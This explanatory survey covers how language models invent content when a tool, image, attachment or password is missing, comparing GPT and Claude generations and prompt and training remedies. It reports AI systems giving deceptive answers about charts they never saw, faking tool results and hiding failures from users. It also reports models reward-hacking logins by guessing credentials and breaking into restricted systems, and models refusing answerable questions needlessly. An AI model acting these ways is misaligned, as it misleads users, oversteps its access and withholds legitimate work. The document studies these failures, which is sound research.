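The larger, newer models rarely invented a tool when they had none, but every model did worse when given an irrelevant one. The prompts partly explain this. With no tools, the system prompt only described the model as a helpful assistant. With the irrelevant tool, it told the model to call functions, which implies that a suitable one exists. Unlike the no-tool requests, these requests also didn't name the tool they needed. The scoring was also strict, counting any direct answer to the request as a hallucination, whether or not the model claimed to have used a tool.

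Reasoning raised the rate in every pair, although for Kimi K2 the rate without tools rose only from about three responses to 13. To find out why, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on tasks that always came with the tools they needed. Training it to call tools directly raised its rate without tools from 34.8% to 41.4%, and training it to reason before each call raised it to 90.2%. They attribute the difference to reasoning. But the reasoning version also learned the training tasks much better, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.28, so it may have learned more thoroughly that the right tool is always there.

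A model can also claim that an action happened without making the call. *When2Call* (2025) points out that earlier tests in which the needed tool was missing checked only whether the model made a call, so they would have missed such claims. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting hallucinations in tool-based answers, has a separate category, "Missing Tool", for answers in which a model offers an action that no available tool can perform, or claims to have already done it, such as booking a reservation or sending a message.

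## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared

In 2023 and 2024, several groups of researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since replaced by OpenAI, on the same prompts. GPT-4 invented less in most of these comparisons, in some cases mainly because it declined to answer more often. In one legal test, it invented about twice as much as GPT-3.5.

### Summaries of links that ChatGPT couldn't open

In early 2023 ChatGPT had no access to the web, but users often pasted in a link and asked for a summary. In *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, the programmer Willison (2023) tested how it responded to four links to nonexistent articles on the news site Ars Technica. The wording of one link suggested that Taylor Swift was secretly a panda, and that of another suggested that she had discovered a new breed of panda. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, declined to summarize either article because the stories were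 fictional.

The other two links were about Swift arguing for science education and differed only in their dates. ChatGPT declined to summarise the link dated March 2023 because it treated that date as being in the future. It summarised the one dated March 2021, describing a tweet that Swift had supposedly sent to mark a science teachers' conference.

In all three refusals, ChatGPT left out the real reason, which was that it couldn't open any link. It abstained without flagging the missing input, and its replies were misleading enough that Willison briefly wondered whether OpenAI had added web access. ChatGPT behaved much like the listeners in Lewis's account, who accept an unsurprising presupposition and resist a strange one. When Willison pasted in a link to a Google document, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the document, but then asked for a publicly accessible link, which it couldn't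 have opened either.

GPT-4 was less consistent than GPT-3.5. When asked to list the processors on a Microsoft web page, it replied that it couldn't access live websites, whereas GPT-3.5 had produced a list. But when given the 2021 link about Swift, GPT-4 invented an opinion piece by Swift for Ars Technica, which was incompatible with the article GPT-3.5 had invented from the same link. Willison could find no pattern in when GPT-4 would decline.

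These reports are directly relevant to missing input, because the prompts refer to pages the model never received. But they cover only a handful of prompts, too few to estimate how often models fabricate. The null-shot experiment also withheld input from both generations, but its accuracy scores don't show which generation fabricated more.

### Rates from larger studies

The larger studies measured related errors. Someone who asks for references assumes that suitable publications exist and that the model can name them. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked each model for 42 short literature reviews on subjects such as Stonehenge and e-cigarettes, each with at least five scholarly sources. They searched for all 636 cited works. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of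 ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, took 11 published reviews of treatments for shoulder injuries and asked the models to find trials that met the same criteria. Suitable publications existed, unlike Willison's articles, but no search had added them to the context, so the models had to rely on parametric knowledge.

Two other studies asked models questions with false premises. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, used about 125 of them, such as "When did the UK adopt the Euro?" They graded each answer in two ways. Relaxed grading required the model to point out the false premise, while strict grading also failed any answer with an inaccurate or possibly outdated detail. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked what a named judge had argued in a dissent the judge never wrote, and in what year the US Supreme Court had overruled a decision that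 still stood. They also asked whether invented cases, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong", were real.

| Request | What counts as a hallucination or failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| References for an essay (Walters and Wilder) | No real work matches the title and authors, even roughly | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |
| Trials for a medical review (Chelli and colleagues) | At least two of title, first author and year are wrong | 39.6% of 139 | 28.6% of 119 |
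| False-premise question, relaxed grading (Vu and colleagues) | The answer doesn't clearly correct the premise | 44.4% | 33.1% |
| False-premise question, strict grading (Vu and colleagues) | As above, or any detail is wrong or may be outdated | 57.3% | 66.1% |
| Non-existent Supreme Court dissent (Dahl and colleagues) | The answer accepts the premise | 33.8% of 1,000 | 69.1% of 1,000 |
| Overruling that never happened (Dahl and colleagues) | The answer accepts the premise | 82.1% of 1,000 | 53.1% of 1,000 |
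| Invented Supreme Court case (Dahl and colleagues) | The model answers that the case is real | 66.1% of 1,000 | 0% of 1,000 |

Vu and colleagues published accuracy, so their rows show 100% minus that figure. The GPT-3.5 column gives their result for ChatGPT. Some of these failures are refusals or vague answers rather than invented ones.

### Fabricated references

The essay references show how much the choice of measure matters. Walters and Wilder found a real work behind 101 of GPT-3.5's 222 references and 340 of GPT-4's 414, which leaves 121 and 74 fabrications:

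- GPT-3.5: 121 / 222 = 54.5%
- GPT-4: 74 / 414 = 17.9%
- Absolute difference: 54.5 − 17.9 = 36.6 percentage points
- Ratio: 54.5 / 17.9 = 3.0

A reference from GPT-3.5 was therefore three times as likely to be fabricated as one from GPT-4. But GPT-4 cited almost twice as many works, so the average number of fabrications per essay fell only from 2.9 to 1.8.

All of GPT-4's essays had at least the five sources requested, while 12 of GPT-3.5's had fewer, so GPT-4 clearly didn't improve here by citing less. Substantive errors appeared in 24% of its references to real works, compared with 43% of GPT-3.5's. But both models fabricated 70% of their references to book chapters, although there were only 33 such references in all.

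One GPT-3.5 essay did include a warning that its bibliography entries were samples, not actual sources. Five essays went beyond invented references and were written up as studies with their own methods and results. One of these, by GPT-4, reported correlation coefficients and p-values for data that didn't exist, much like the imaginary survey of 1,200 employees.

The medical comparison is less favourable to GPT-4. GPT-4's hallucination rate was 11 points lower than GPT-3.5's, but Chelli and colleagues report a significance test only for those two models and Google's Bard together. Bard hallucinated 91.4% of its references. A simple test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 found 84 real papers and GPT-4 found 85. GPT-4's rate was lower because its lists were shorter and contained 21 fewer hallucinated papers.

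The researchers tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept the longer list. This may have raised the fabrication rates for both models, since a model that has run out of papers it can recall can only lengthen its list by inventing more. Fabricated references persisted after GPT-4, and *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* later found them in the output of all but one of the AI tools it tested.

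### Dissents that nobody wrote

The false-premise questions about dissents come closest to missing input, because they ask for the contents of a document. But these dissents don't exist, whereas a user who forgets an attachment usually has the document. GPT-4 described a nonexistent dissent's argument about twice as often as GPT-3.5 did. The gap was similar for federal appeals court cases, at 84.2% for GPT-4 and 40.8% for GPT-3.5.

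GPT-3.5 may not have recognised the false premise more often, though. Dahl and colleagues counted any response that didn't provide the requested information as a success, including replies such as "I don't have details of that case". Llama 2 did very well on this test partly by claiming that real cases or judges didn't exist. The study gives no abstention rates for these questions, so it can't show how GPT-3.5 avoided providing the requested information.

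On the overruling question, the order was reversed, and GPT-4 accepted the premise less often than GPT-3.5. The prompt told the models to provide only the year, so they could not object without breaking the instruction. GPT-4 evidently broke it more often.

The ranking also depends on how strictly answers are graded. In a study by Vu and colleagues, GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT under relaxed grading but worse under strict grading. Vu and colleagues propose measuring hallucination by the gap between a model's two scores. By that measure, GPT-4 would be much worse than ChatGPT, with a gap of 33 points compared with 13.

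But strict grading also penalised answers that were merely cautious. One sample question asks how much Elon Musk paid for the games company Activision Blizzard, which Musk never bought. The sample response correctly states that Musk had not bought it as of September 2021, when the model's training data ended, but fails under strict grading because it unnecessarily adds that it can't report on anything later. Vu and colleagues attribute most of the drop for ChatGPT and GPT-4 to outdated answers and refusals. The relaxed scores are therefore the better guide to fabrication, and on those GPT-4 leads by 11 points, though the set of questions is fairly small.

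### Fabricating less or answering less

A model can lower its fabrication rate by knowing more, by recognising what it doesn't know, or by declining more questions of every kind. If w is the share of questions a model answers wrongly and a is the share on which it abstains, its error rate on the questions it does answer is

w / (1 − a)

Dahl and colleagues asked for the citations of 5,000 cases from the federal district courts, giving three worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave a wrong citation for 94.2% of the cases and GPT-4 for only 27.0%. But GPT-3.5 abstained on 5.4% and GPT-4 on 72.9%, so the error rates on the questions they answered were

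- GPT-3.5: 0.942 / (1 − 0.054) = 99.6%
- GPT-4: 0.270 / (1 − 0.729) = 99.6%

GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at recalling these citations. Its only advantage was that it declined to give one, which still helps a lawyer, who can look the citation up.

When asked for quotations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed substantially only if the prompt included examples. The models had to quote word for word from a court opinion that wasn't in the context. Without examples, both abstained on at least 99.9% of the appeals court cases. When the prompt included three real quotations from famous cases, GPT-3.5 never abstained and every quotation it gave was wrong. GPT-4 still abstained on 36.3% of the cases and gave a wrong quotation for the rest. The examples showed what an answer should look like but contained none of the text the models needed.

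In other tests, GPT-4 was better at telling good questions from bad ones. It accepted none of the invented Supreme Court cases, but it denied the existence of 20.4% of the real ones, compared with 0.4% for GPT-3.5. Because GPT-4 accepted the other 79.6%, the figures don't support Dahl and colleagues' conclusion that it simply prefers to deny that any case exists. GPT-3.5 came much closer to giving the same answer every time, accepting 99.9% of the real district court cases and 96.8% of the invented ones. The invented names may have helped GPT-4 if they sounded more modern than those of real cases, some of which date from the 1790s.

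Vu and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave the models search results and asked them to check the premise before answering. GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-premise questions rose from 36.3% to 59.7% under strict grading, but its accuracy on valid questions fell from 62.5% to 27.1%. The instruction had mostly made it more likely to reject any premise, true or false. GPT-4 improved from 71.0% to 77.4% on false-premise questions and lost only about three points on valid ones.

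Even so, GPT-4 refused to answer more often in some settings. Without search results, it refused 60% of questions about fast-changing facts, such as an actor's most recent film, while ChatGPT refused 16%. Refusing these questions is reasonable because training data that ended in 2021 doesn't include later changes.

### Was it size or training?

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on nine internal sets of questions designed to provoke false answers. The score measured agreement with an ideal human response. Because the tests are internal, outsiders can't work out how much of the gain came from better knowledge and how much from more careful wording. The tests also concern false facts rather than missing input. *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a smaller comparison on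 a medical licence exam, has the same limitation. It found hallucinations in 15% of ChatGPT's answers and 7% of GPT-4's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The technical report has better evidence about the cause in its results on TruthfulQA, a public set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the tempting wrong answer is the proverb that you can't. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pretraining alone, but much better after preference training. The improvement on this test therefore seems to have come largely from training on human preferences, and little from greater size or more pretraining.

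OpenAI didn't check whether the data for the later training contained TruthfulQA questions, which could have inflated the improvement. *HalluLens* (2025) also points out that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or outdated, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more truthful model.

Preference training doesn't reliably have this effect in other models. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after training on human preferences, with most of the loss coming from the initial supervised stage. The result probably depends on what the training data reward, and OpenAI has not described GPT-4's data.

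The same training reduced GPT-4's calibration and may have made it sound surer of its mistakes. Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.190 on their legal questions, compared with 0.099 for GPT-3.5. They estimated confidence by asking each question ten more times and counting how often the model repeated its original answer. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-4 can be too gullible when a user states something obviously false, which fits its poor results on the imaginary dissents.

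The effect of size is harder to assess because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size. Vu and colleagues found that larger models were no better at rejecting false premises in two Google model families, T5 and PaLM. Even the largest model, with 540 billion weights, corrected fewer than 2% of false premises when asked directly. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 corrected between about a quarter and two thirds, depending on the model and the grading, and the researchers infer that OpenAI probably trained them to handle such questions. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, corrected 5.6%.

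GPT-4's essays cited more than three times as many real books and articles as GPT-3.5's. More caution wouldn't help a model name more real works, so GPT-4 probably had more bibliographic knowledge in its weights, whether from greater size or better data. That knowledge wouldn't help it handle a missing attachment. The improvements most relevant to missing input are in recognising a bad premise and declining to answer, and these also varied most with the prompt and the grading.

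The names "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-4" also cover several models each. Vu and colleagues tested both an older GPT-3.5 model and ChatGPT. Under relaxed grading, the older model corrected 32.3% of the false premises and ChatGPT corrected 55.6%, a gap about twice as large as the one between ChatGPT and GPT-4. Walters and Wilder used the versions available in April 2023, and Chelli and colleagues used those available in July. Dahl and colleagues compared a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023 with a preview of GPT-4 Turbo from November, so the high rate of invented dissents may not apply to the GPT-4 that wrote Walters and Wilder's essays in April.

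## How newer models compare, from o3 onward

Most of the evidence on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from related errors, such as invented references. For models from 2025 onwards, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested the problem directly by withholding images, tools and attachments from their own models, and have published the results in system cards. However, the developers decide what to test and how to score it, and both have changed their methods from one card to the next.

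### Chart questions without the charts

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested two reasoning models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, with all the images removed. It classed 87% of the responses from o3, its previous leading model, as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI calls a response deceptive when it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned. A response that gives a value from a chart the model never received fits this definition, since it implies that the model looked at the chart.

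The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, reports a rate of 88.8% for that model on prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer, and 54% on prompts with lenient ones. The table also includes two other tests that the cards classify as deception tests. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from the August card, and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from the December one.

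| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict format | 87% (formats not separated) | 9% (formats not separated) | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browser | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

OpenAI traced part of the rise to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer". Any integer satisfies this instruction, but saying that the chart is missing breaks it. In OpenAI's account, GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining. No software prevented the model from replying in words.

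The lenient prompts show that this is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.1 answered about equally often under both kinds of prompt, so strict formats made almost no difference to it. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate rose by

- strict format: 88.8 − 34.3 = 54.5 percentage points
- lenient format: 54 − 34.1 = 19.9 percentage points

If the lenient figure shows what would have happened without the strict formats, those formats account for about 35 of the 54.5 points, and something else accounts for the other 20 or so. Even with more freedom over the form of its answer, GPT-5.2 answered more than half of the questions about charts it didn't have.

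The split between strict and lenient prompts is rough, because OpenAI doesn't say whether both sets contain the same questions, and a lenient prompt may still ask for a short answer. But OpenAI's explanation fits what Usman found with the later GPT-5.5, which fabricated when a form left no room to report a problem and hardly ever otherwise. OpenAI could test its explanation in the same way, by adding "or write 'no image'" to the strict prompts.

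### Why the figures don't form one series

The missing-chart results were 87% for o3, 9% for GPT-5, 34% for GPT-5.1 and 89% for GPT-5.2. The fall from o3 to GPT-5 and the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 are well supported, because each pair of results comes from one card. The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is much less certain, because those two results come from different cards.

In the August card, OpenAI counted responses it classed as deceptive, while the December card describes measuring whether the model attempts an answer. A reply such as "I can't see the chart, but plots like this usually have two peaks" attempts an answer but isn't deceptive, so the same model could get a higher rate in December than in August. The figures in the December table are still labeled deception rates, so the grading may have changed less than the description suggests. OpenAI also warns that it retests older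 models using their latest versions, so their results can differ from those at launch.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have nearly the same rates on the broken-browser and coding tests, although these figures also come from different cards. Either the missing-chart measure became stricter or GPT-5.1 got worse at this one task, and there isn't enough published data to tell which.

In ordinary use, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1. OpenAI ran automatic monitors over the models' reasoning in a large sample of real conversations from before the release, and found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's traffic and 7.7% of GPT-5.1's. These figures cover many kinds of behaviour, including invented citations and false accounts of what a tool returned, and missing images are probably too rare to affect the total. If one prompt in a thousand lacked its image, a rise from 34% to 89% in deception on those prompts would add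 only about 0.05 percentage points.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also miss the problem when the model doesn't notice that a chart is missing. The reasoning may describe the same imaginary chart as the answer, leaving no mismatch to detect.

### When the browser returns an error

In the broken-browser test, the questions require a web search, but every call to the browsing tool returns an error. The rate fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5 and has stayed near 9% since. GPT-5.2 kept this improvement but got worse on missing charts.

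One likely reason is that the model can read about the failure in an error message, whereas an image that OpenAI removed leaves no trace in the context. Usman's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fit this explanation, since the model fabricated only when there was no note about the missing input. The format of the questions could also explain the difference, since OpenAI mentions strict output requirements only for the charts.

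Some tasks in the coding test resemble a wrong attachment, because the request refers to code that isn't in the codebase the model is working in. GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, because the model made an honest attempt instead of claiming to have succeeded without trying. That is fair, but a programmer who wanted a small repair and received a new program would still need to know that the model had the wrong files.

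### OpenAI's cards after GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) replaces the missing-chart and broken-browser tests with an estimate of how often deception would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI took anonymised conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply for each, and labelled the new replies automatically. This better reflects what most users will encounter, but it would reveal a change in how the model treats missing images only if enough of those users had forgotten to attach one. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to check that nothing has become much worse.

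The card does have one relevant result, from a test on health conversations. GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 did. According to OpenAI, this made its answers more precise when the user had already given enough information, but made it worse at asking when information might be missing. The overall score on this part of the test doesn't reflect that decline, since it rose from 94.5% to 96.6%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar drop in questions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in tool use.

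Asking less is partly a design goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists among the model's strengths that it "asks for less guidance" than earlier models. This is useful when the user has already supplied everything the model needs. But a model can also ask less because it guesses at missing input, and measuring how often it asks doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Both points are relevant to GPT-5's low rate with missing charts, because the CharXiv test closely resembled its training tasks. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 in training for admitting that it couldn't do a task, including when an image was missing.

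OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page collects the company's cards and lists updates to the GPT-6 series as late as October 2026. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't seem to have its own card, so its rate for missing images appears to be unpublished.

### Anthropic's thousand prompts

Anthropic's test is closer to the case of the forgotten report. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two sets of 500 prompts that test for what Anthropic calls input hallucinations. In one set, the prompt asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for this. In the other, the prompt may name an attachment that isn't there, refer to an earlier conversation that never took place, or contain a placeholder that was never filled in. The model should flag the missing tool or ask for the missing material.

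Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate on both sets. When it lacked a tool, it consistently told the user so and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. Earlier Claude models often wrote out an imaginary tool call and result as if a real tool had run.

The chart of these results appears to contradict the text. Its caption labels the bars as hallucination rates, which would mean that Mythos Preview, with the tallest bars, hallucinated most. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, instead describes the bars as the share of responses without a hallucination, which is 84.8% for missing tools and 93.8% for missing context.

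The summary's reading is almost certainly right, because no other reading agrees with Anthropic's text. It also fits the card's warning that the choice of prompts makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it is, since that model's bar for missing tools reaches only 26.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also labels its chart of the two sets as non-hallucination rates.

The same mistake seems to appear in the Mythos Preview card's results on false premises. The caption says the figures are dishonesty rates, and Mythos Preview has the highest, 80.0%, but the text describes it as the most consistent model. Anyone who copied the April figures with their captions would mistake Anthropic's best model on these tests for its worst. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had labeling errors, and its change log records that several figures had carried the wrong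 model name.

The next table subtracts each bar's value from 100% to give a hallucination rate. For some models, the summary shows only that they did no better than the best earlier model, so the table gives a lower limit for their rates.

| Hallucination rate | Tool missing | Context missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 38.2% | at least 19.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | at least 38.2% | 19.2% |
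| Opus 4.5 | 64.9% | at least 19.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 74.0% | at least 19.2% |

When context was missing, Mythos Preview hallucinated on about 31 of the 500 prompts and Sonnet 4.6 on about 96, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The rates for Opus 4.6 overstate how often it hallucinates, because Anthropic selected prompts on which it tended to do so. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test built only from the first model's failures, the first would do very badly, while the second would still fail only about 10% of the time and so seem much better, even though the two are equally reliable.

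The filtering may also distort the results of other Claude models, though less, if they tend to fail on the same prompts as Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.8 card mentions the filtering only for the missing-tool prompts, so the missing-context results may be less distorted.

Anthropic's rates can't be compared with OpenAI's either. Anthropic deliberately chose difficult prompts, and it counts a missing-tool response as a hallucination when the model invents the tool's output and leads the user to believe that the tool ran. OpenAI's December measure counts any attempt to answer a question about a missing chart.

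### From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.1

Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did best of all the models on the missing-tool prompts. On prompts with missing attachments or other missing references, it did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and worse than Mythos Preview, though Anthropic notes that the confidence intervals overlap.

Opus 4.8 improved more clearly at telling users about problems. Anthropic gave the models records of coding work that had partly failed and asked for a summary. Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Another test used programs that handled faulty data badly, for example by treating a broken measurement as zero. The models mainly failed by noticing the problem but reporting the resulting number anyway, which Opus 4.8 never did. The prompts in these tests aren't missing any input, but the results suggest that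 a developer can reduce reporting failures even in models that already detect the problem.

The next Claude models are harder to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic reports that hallucination is markedly lower in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, leaves the two sets of 500 prompts out of its section on hallucinations. It reports a score called "input hallucination", but this now means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages, so a model that misread a file it had received would also score badly.

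Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models, according to scores from about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one model probed another and a judge rated the behaviour on several dozen scales. The judge was Mythos 5, which is closely related to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare models rather than as absolute measures, because the judge applies nearly every scale to every session, including sessions in which nothing was missing.

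Some of the other honesty results in this card got worse. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to assert something false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when the system prompt pushed it to.

Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary English to examine transcripts its monitors had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one recurring pattern, which Anthropic labels "fabrication awareness", the model made something up while its activations represented the content as fabricated. These cases would be reporting failures, but the tool's descriptions could be wrong, and a sample of suspicious transcripts can't show how common the pattern is.

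There doesn't seem to be a comparable rate for Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

### A login screen and no password

Newer Claude models have not visibly improved at handling one kind of missing input, login credentials. Part of Anthropic's training has the model operate a computer through its screen. In a small fraction of these tasks, the model reached a login page without having been given a username or password. Attempts scored higher when the model guessed common credentials, such as "admin" with the password "admin123". In more extreme cases, the model created new access keys to get round the login.

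Anthropic then tested the models in other computer environments where this problem hadn't appeared during training. All of its released models, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess the login in every run. In around 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious, such as breaking into parts of the system it wasn't supposed to use.

A model that lacks a password has much the same choice as one with a missing attachment, because it can ask for what it lacks or carry on without it. Guessing the password isn't fabrication, since the model doesn't present the guess as something the user supplied. In this case, training rewarded carrying on, and the behavior spread to new tasks. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and has temporarily removed them from future training.

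### Release date, size and training

Rates of inventing missing input have fallen a lot since o3, but not steadily. When charts were missing, GPT-5.2 reversed much of OpenAI's earlier improvement within four months, at least on prompts with a strict format. The Claude models improved more consistently at reporting that a tool was missing, but their rate of guessing passwords stayed at 100%. A model's release date is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle a particular kind of missing input.

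Size isn't a much better guide, judging by product tiers. Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier, invented tool results far less often than Opus 4.5, though the choice of prompts may exaggerate the difference. On the same prompts, Opus 4.8 invented them less often than Mythos Preview, despite being less capable overall. The larger model did better on false premises, as is more usual, with Haiku 4.5 consistently rejecting 56.7% of them and Opus 4.6 rejecting 76.0%. These results make sense if larger models mainly know more, which would help them spot a false premise but not a missing tool.

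Very small models seem to be at a disadvantage, since most of the open ones in Usman's experiment fabricated in nearly every trial. Among larger models from different developers, independent tests show wide gaps that size and release date don't obviously explain. In Vohra's study of missing scans, for example, GPT-5.4 fabricated much more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A good result on one test also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, did well when it had no tools, but its successor, Kimi K3, did badly with the unsuitable pictures in Miah and colleagues' test.

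Training choices are the explanation that best fits the results. From o3 to GPT-5, accuracy on SimpleQA without web access rose only from 54% to 55%, while the share of wrong answers fell from 46% to 40%. The abstention rate on AbstentionBench rose from 44% to 53%. The rate at which the model answered questions about missing charts fell by 78 percentage points. A general increase in knowledge or caution would probably have produced a more even improvement. The largest gains came in the kinds of tasks where OpenAI had rewarded the model for admitting failure.

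Both the password guessing and OpenAI's account of GPT-5.2 link a failure to something the training favoured. This is not a controlled comparison, because successive models differ in many ways at once and outsiders have to rely on the developers' descriptions of what changed. But if training does explain these failures, training on one kind of missing input may do little for the others, and a developer can undo the gain in the next model by putting more weight on exact obedience to instructions.

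## What makes models say that the input is missing

A user or developer can change the prompt, a model's maker can change its training, and the software between the user and the model can check whether the input is there. With most of these remedies, a model that flags more missing input usually also turns down some complete requests.

### One sentence in the prompt

An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested one on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Each prompt contained a three-part question and reference material that usually covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a question about British visas asked whether the applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members are covered. One version of the material covered the surcharge and the family members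 but not whether healthcare is then free, which makes it easy for a model to fill the gap with "it's free for all of you".

The default prompt only introduced the material and described the model as an advisory assistant. In the other condition, Mohammadi added an instruction to "Answer only from the reference material above" and to point out any part the material didn't cover.

| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
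|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim about an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported claim added to a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| No answer to a covered part | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

One sentence of instruction can't give a model an ability it lacks, so both models must already have been able to tell, nearly always, which parts the material left out. The default figures measure what the models do without instructions on how to use the material. This default isn't clearly wrong, because the prompt never said that the material was the only permitted source, and many users would welcome an answer from general knowledge. But users can't tell which sentences came from the material.

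The instruction had a cost for Llama, which withheld 7% of the answers it could have given. Haiku showed no such cost.

This is a small pilot, though. Mohammadi wrote all 30 cases and did all the hand checks. Haiku's 0% comes from about 200 answers to only 25 different prompts on five subjects, so the true rate could be several per cent. The scoring also accepted answers that didn't mention an uncovered part, so Haiku may not have flagged every gap, even though it invented nothing in these answers.

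Haiku also served as the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, unsupported claims about uncovered parts were still rare with the instruction, at 2% for Haiku and 9% for Llama. But Sonnet found unsupported additions in 17% and 19% of the covered parts. In many of the remaining failures, the model overstated the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "No".

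In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), three small models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. But when Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions despite an explicit instruction to abstain, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Such an instruction makes a model check whether it has enough material, but not whether the material is right, so the model would probably accept last year's version of a report.

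Instructions to abstain can also cause many more needless refusals with images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, such an instruction cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on black and wrong pictures from 45% to 7%, but the model then declined 38% of the questions that came with the right picture, up from 2%. When the model had to first classify whether the picture supported the question, its mirage rate fell below 1%, but needless refusals rose to 71%.

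An instruction may also work only while it is in the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When tested without the instruction, the model handled none of the unanswerable questions correctly. A user who forgets to attach a file is unlikely to add such an instruction, but a developer can keep it permanently in the system prompt, where the paper recommends putting it.

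### Rewarding the admission

A developer has to reward models in training for flagging missing input to make this their default. For GPT-5, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle, such as no network access. In others, OpenAI switched off a tool the model needed or made it return error codes. OpenAI also removed important content from users' requests, such as the image that a question was about.

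Ordinary training rarely rewards a model for reporting that something is missing, but these tasks do. After training on them, GPT-5 did far better than o3 when charts were missing, and it was less deceptive with 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding tests. The two models also differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole improvement. The published results cover how often GPT-5 bluffs or fails to abstain, but not how often it reports a problem that doesn't exist, which is a possible side effect of the training.

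Experiments on small open models do measure this. Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion weights, on about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, a guess scored 0 and "I don't know" scored 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly identified what was missing.

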